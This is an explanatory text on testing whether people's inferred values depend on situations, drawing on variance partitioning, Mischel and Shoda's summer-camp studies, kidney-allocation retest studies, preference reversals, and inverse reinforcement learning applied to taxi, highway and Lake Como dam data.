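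If several values of K pass these checks, the analyst can report what stays the same across them. SWIRL's fourth mode mostly split exploration in two, so the evidence for the water and home goals doesn't depend on whether the mice have three modes or four.

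## Do people's values recur when the same situation returns?

Suppose every check on the number of contexts supports dividing the commuter's mornings into two kinds, hurried and unhurried. The hurried pattern might still come from one bad period at work and never appear again. Before calling the reward inferred from those hurried mornings a situational value, an analyst needs to observe the commuter running late on other occasions and find the same reward.

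### What would count as a situational value?

The most direct check is to fit the reward separately to each half of the year. Each half has about 125 working mornings, 50 of them late. Sampling error alone will typically make the two estimates of the late-morning log-odds of taking the fast road differ by about 0.67, even if the true value stays at 2.20. The two estimates need to be much closer to each other than to the log-odds for ordinary mornings, which are 3.58 lower. If estimates for two different contexts differ no more than two estimates for the same context, the analyst has no evidence that the context matters.

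The analyst also has to recognise a late morning without looking at which road the commuter took. If "late" means "took the fast road", the pattern will return every time by definition. A switching model infers the context from the choices, so the analyst needs an outside record, such as the commuter's calendar, to tell whether a situation has returned.

Even a perfect retest can't rule out a habit. A commuter who turns onto the toll road without thinking whenever the clock shows ten to nine will do the same in both halves of the year. A reward should also predict choices between actions that weren't available before. Suppose roadworks close the toll road, and an equally fast express train starts running at the same price. Someone who values speed when late will take the train, whereas the habit gives no reason to take it. This check still assumes that the commuter pursues their rewards fairly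 well, because without that assumption no choice reveals a reward.

### Splitting up the variation

Suppose two commuters, Ann and Ben, say what toll they would pay at most, once on an ordinary morning and once on a late one, in March and again in June:

| | Ordinary, March | Ordinary, June | Late, March | Late, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $3 | $1 | $9 | $11 |
| Ben | $3 | $5 | $5 | $3 |

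We can write the answer of person $p$ in context $c$ on occasion $o$ as

$$y_{pco}=\mu+a_p+b_c+g_{pc}+e_{pco}.$$

The overall average $\mu$ is $5. Ann averages $6 and Ben $4, so the person effects $a_p$ are +1 and −1. Late mornings average $7 and ordinary ones $3, so the context effects $b_c$ are +2 and −2. If these effects added up, Ann would pay $8 on late mornings. She pays $10 on average, so her person-by-context effect $g_{pc}$ on those mornings is +2. Each answer differs by $1 from that person's average for that kind of morning, and this difference is the residual $e_{pco}$.

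The average squared effects are 1 for person, 4 for context, 4 for person by context and 1 for the residual. They add up to 10, the total variance of the eight answers. The context part comes from the average change across Ann and Ben when they are late. The person-by-context part arises because lateness matters a great deal to Ann and not at all to Ben. With so few answers, noise alone would add about 0.25 to each of the first three parts, so both 4s are well above what retest variation would produce.

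In March, lateness adds $6 to Ann's answer and $2 to Ben's. The June answers are needed to tell whether that gap is a lasting difference between them or a fluctuation. Lakey's chapter in Beckmann and Wood's *Dynamic Personality Science* (2017) takes a similar variance-partitioning approach to personality.

### Children who are aggressive in some situations

Psychologists argued over this distinction for a long time. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts how Theodore Newcomb studied extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp in the 1920s, using daily records of their behaviour in 21 situations. If extraversion were a fixed trait, the boys who talked most at meals should also have played alone the least. But the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, and later researchers repeatedly found similar results.

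Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 is consistent with two explanations. Once we remove the effect that a situation has on everyone, the correlation between two different situations equals the person's share of the remaining variance, so that share is 14%. The correlation between two occasions in the same situation equals the person's share plus the person-by-context share, which Newcomb's figure doesn't measure. If the other 86% is noise, a boy's behaviour in the same situation will also correlate at only 0.14 from one occasion to the next. If 66% is person by context and 20% is noise, the same-situation correlation will be 0.80.

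According to Mischel, most psychologists chose the noise explanation and averaged each person's behaviour over many situations. Averaging works well for finding overall differences between people. If behaviour in single situations correlates at 0.14, averages over two sets of 21 situations would correlate at about 0.77. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) found this pattern in reports that 42 people gave on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent, while people's averages tended to be highly stable. But averaging removes person-by-context differences along with the noise, so stable averages are compatible with both explanations.

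*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes a 1994 study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright that could separate them. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 through six weeks at a residential summer camp, for an average of 167 hours per child. They recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them time out.

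The researchers first scored each child's verbal aggression in each situation relative to the other children's. This removes the tendency of nearly everyone to be more aggressive when teased than when praised. They then divided the occasions into two samples and correlated each child's five scores in one sample with their five in the other. If each child had a fixed level of aggression plus noise, these correlations should average zero.

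The correlation was 0.89 for one child and 0.49 for another. The first child was more than two standard deviations above the norm when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child made a friendly approach. A correlation between two sets of only five numbers is unreliable. Unrelated scores would reach 0.49 or more about one time in five, and 0.89 or more about one time in fifty. The conclusion therefore depends on the whole group rather than on these two children, and Mischel reports that, collectively, the children showed stable and distinctive patterns. Mischel and his colleagues had expected much of the variation to be random, so they weren't claiming that every change of behaviour has a cause in the situation.

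These results are hard to explain with one stable disposition plus error. The patterns pass two of the tests for a situational value, because they returned in the same situations and differed between situations by more than chance. But they don't show what the children wanted. A child who shouts when an adult issues a warning may want to be left alone, may expect punishment anyway, or may have learnt that shouting works. Mischel and Shoda explain the patterns by a mixture of goals, expectations, feelings and ways of interpreting the situation. To single out the goals, the researchers would have had to give the children new ways to respond.

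The camp study is also useful for choosing context features. Earlier studies had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. Shoda and colleagues instead asked children and staff to describe particular children and looked for the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The descriptions repeatedly mentioned whether an encounter was friendly or hostile and whether the other person was an adult or a child. A child can have both friendly and hostile encounters in the dining hall, so a model that used "dining hall" as its context would average over them.

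### Asking the same moral question again

Retests matter just as much for preference data. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in eight respects, such as life expectancy gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

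On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. A retest will differ from the first test more often than that. Someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time will give two different answers 32% of the time when asked the same question twice. So if a developer finds that a third of a person's answers to hard questions change between home and work, about as many could have changed if the person had been asked twice in the same place.

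People were less consistent on comparisons where the fitted models predicted a nearly even choice. Keswani and colleagues argue from this and similar associations that the changes are more than random noise, but a fixed value with random error predicts the same pattern. Under a Boltzmann policy, a person picks the less favoured answer 6% of the time when the rewards differ by 2.75 and 20% of the time when they differ by 1.39, so answers change more often on close comparisons even when the reward is fixed.

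Changes that build up over time are better evidence against a fixed value. If a person's values are fixed and their errors are independent, two sessions a week apart should agree as well as two sessions a day apart. In this study, agreement between a person's sessions fell as the gap between them grew, although the correlation was only −0.12. The researchers also trained a separate model on each of a person's sessions and tested it on that person's later sessions. For the 153 people who were least stable by both of the study's measures, the models' errors increased with the number of questions since training for three of the four starting sessions.

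Many of the more consistent people changed in a different way, relying more and more on the features they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues give two possible explanations, which would produce the same choices. People may have worked out what they thought as they went along, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have become tired and stopped weighing everything, in which case the earlier answers are better.

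This instability limits how well any model can predict. Models trained on one person's answers made about 16 percentage points more errors for the least stable group than for the most stable. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Even a perfect model will be wrong 20% of the time about someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time, so the extra errors don't show that the unstable people's values changed.

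Neither kidney study tested whether values depend on the situation, because the sessions weren't meant to differ in any relevant way. They measure the residual, along with some slow drift. Each repeated question also appeared twice within a session, so the residual can be separated from the drift. If answers from the same session agree more often than answers from different sessions, something about the person changed between days. Keswani and colleagues report a stability score that combines repeats within a session and repeats across sessions.

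### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued, more radically, that people often have no ready-made preference to report and construct one when asked. In their best-known demonstration, people tended to choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but asked a higher price to sell the second bet. Random error around one set of values can't explain such a systematic reversal.

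Moral judgements can reverse in a similar way. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports complete reversals between a rating task and another task, both when different people did each task and when the same people did both. People's susceptibility to these reversals correlated with their faith in their intuition. The paper concludes that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment, in response to the context and the task.

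A retest doesn't easily distinguish constructed preferences from stable situational values, because people who construct their preferences the same way each time will show the same preferences whenever the task returns. Someone who always favours the likely win when choosing, and always favours the large prize when setting a price, would give consistent answers on a retest of both tasks. A model with two contexts, "choosing" and "pricing", would fit these data well.

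To tell the two apart, we need to hold the situation fixed and change how people express their preference. If Ann cares more about time when she is late, she should choose the fast road, name a higher price for it and rate it more highly. If she favours the fast road only when she is asked to choose, her preference depends on the act of choosing rather than on being late. The reversals show that this can happen, but not that it happens for every preference. Values that people act on daily may be more settled than judgements about unfamiliar bets or dilemmas. The camp results are also hard to explain if people construct all their values when asked, unless the children constructed the same responses each time. Something stable in each child would then have to guide the construction.

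People's predictions about imagined situations may also differ from what they do when those situations arise. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, used an American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good or poor. The 2018 wave recorded their actual health and whether they worked. Based on the stated probabilities, poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effects estimated from what people did were smaller overall, and were larger for people in their fifties than for those close to retirement age.

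People who fall ill may differ in other ways from people who don't, which complicates the comparison. Méango and colleagues use the stated answers to correct for this. Someone who gives a 90% chance of taking a job whatever the wage is a different type from someone who says 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one, even if both exaggerate. Comparing people who gave similar answers therefore removes much of the difference between types. The corrected estimates stayed close to the ones from actual choices, so they attribute most of the gap to the difference between what people say and what they do.

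In this case, people correctly predicted the direction of change in a new situation but probably misjudged its size. A context-conditional reward built from hypothetical questions could have the same error. For example, a chatbot that asks its user "What would you want if you were in a hurry?" may correctly infer that brevity matters more then but overestimate how much more.

### Rewards inferred from people's behaviour

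Snoswell and colleagues fitted their multiple-intention method to taxi trips recorded in Porto in 2013 and 2014. The road network had 292,604 segments, and the reward depended on 24 features describing the type of road, the number of lanes and the part of the city. A separate clustering procedure suggested about three intentions. They trained the model on 1,000 trips at a time and tested it on 8,000 others.

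In the fitted rewards, a majority of 85 to 90% preferred higher speed limits, and most favoured routes through the northern and western suburbs, where a large ring road runs. The rest preferred other districts or smaller roads. The clusters overlapped much more than the method's theory assumes. Predictions were about equally good from the different starting points tried for the algorithm, but that comparison doesn't show how much better three rewards predict than one.

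Predicting the test trips shows whether the model works on new journeys from the same collection, but not whether the same driver shows the same preference when the same situation returns. The researchers also didn't test the rewards on a changed road network. Snoswell and colleagues mention that a passenger may ask for the cheapest or the quickest route. A driver who follows such requests would appear to switch between two rewards, even though it's the passenger's preference that changes. With driver identities and a record of the requests, an analyst could fit the rewards to trips from one half of the year and test them on trips from the other.

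Other researchers applied the gradient-based method of Ramponi and colleagues to ten people driving on a simulated highway. Each person supplied 50 runs of 40 seconds. The reward penalized not using the right-hand lane when it was free, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. When set to four groups, the method put together three drivers who kept right and overtook slower cars, and five who rarely used the right-hand lane and concentrated on keeping up their speed. The other two drivers each had a group of their own. Adding more groups produced near-copies of the existing ones.

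Drivers generally scored higher on their own group's reward than other drivers did. This is a weak check, because the method had chosen each reward to fit those drivers. The researchers also trained networks to copy individual drivers and found that a copy of one driver sometimes predicted others in the same group poorly. They conclude that people with the same goal can pursue it in different ways. That may be right, but the copies would also predict poorly if the drivers had different goals that three penalties are too crude to separate. Sorting the drivers by half of their runs and then by the other half would have tested whether they stayed in the same groups. It still wouldn't have revealed values that depend on the situation, because the method gives all of a driver's runs the same label.

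A third application comes closest to following values as circumstances change. Since 1946, a dam has controlled how much water leaves Lake Como in northern Italy. The operator has to balance the risk of flooding in the city of Como against the needs of farmers downstream, who want the lake to store snowmelt for the summer. The researchers had daily records for 1946 to 2010 and treated each year as one trajectory. They fitted a reward to every possible run of consecutive years, about 2,000 runs, then searched for the division into periods that fitted best.

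A single reward for the whole record gave floods the most weight. With five periods, the first two, up to 1959, also leaned towards flood control, and the later ones differed sharply:

| Period | Avoiding floods | Meeting water demand | Avoiding drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years together | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 for these two together | |
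| 2003–2010 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The dates fit what happened at the lake. In 1987 it reached its highest level on record, and more floods followed. The summers of 2003, 2005 and 2006 brought extreme droughts. The algorithm wasn't given these events as such, so the match is some evidence that the periods are real. However, the boundary after the great flood comes a year later than the researchers expected. They also chose five periods over four partly because five were easier to interpret, so the match isn't fully independent of that choice.

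The weights themselves are harder to interpret. The researchers warn that when almost all the weight falls on one feature, the features are often badly designed, and the 0.94 weight on floods looks like such a case. An operator who came to believe that floods were more likely would also release more water without caring more about them. Because 65 years is longer than most careers, some of the changes may reflect new people in charge.

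The method divides the years into consecutive blocks, and the strong priority on floods appears in only one of them, so the record doesn't show a value returning with its situation. Data from the years after 2010 could test whether it does. If the priority depends on the situation, the weight on floods should rise again after the next major flood and fall again in a long drought, under the same operator. A permanent change in the operator's policy should not produce this pattern.
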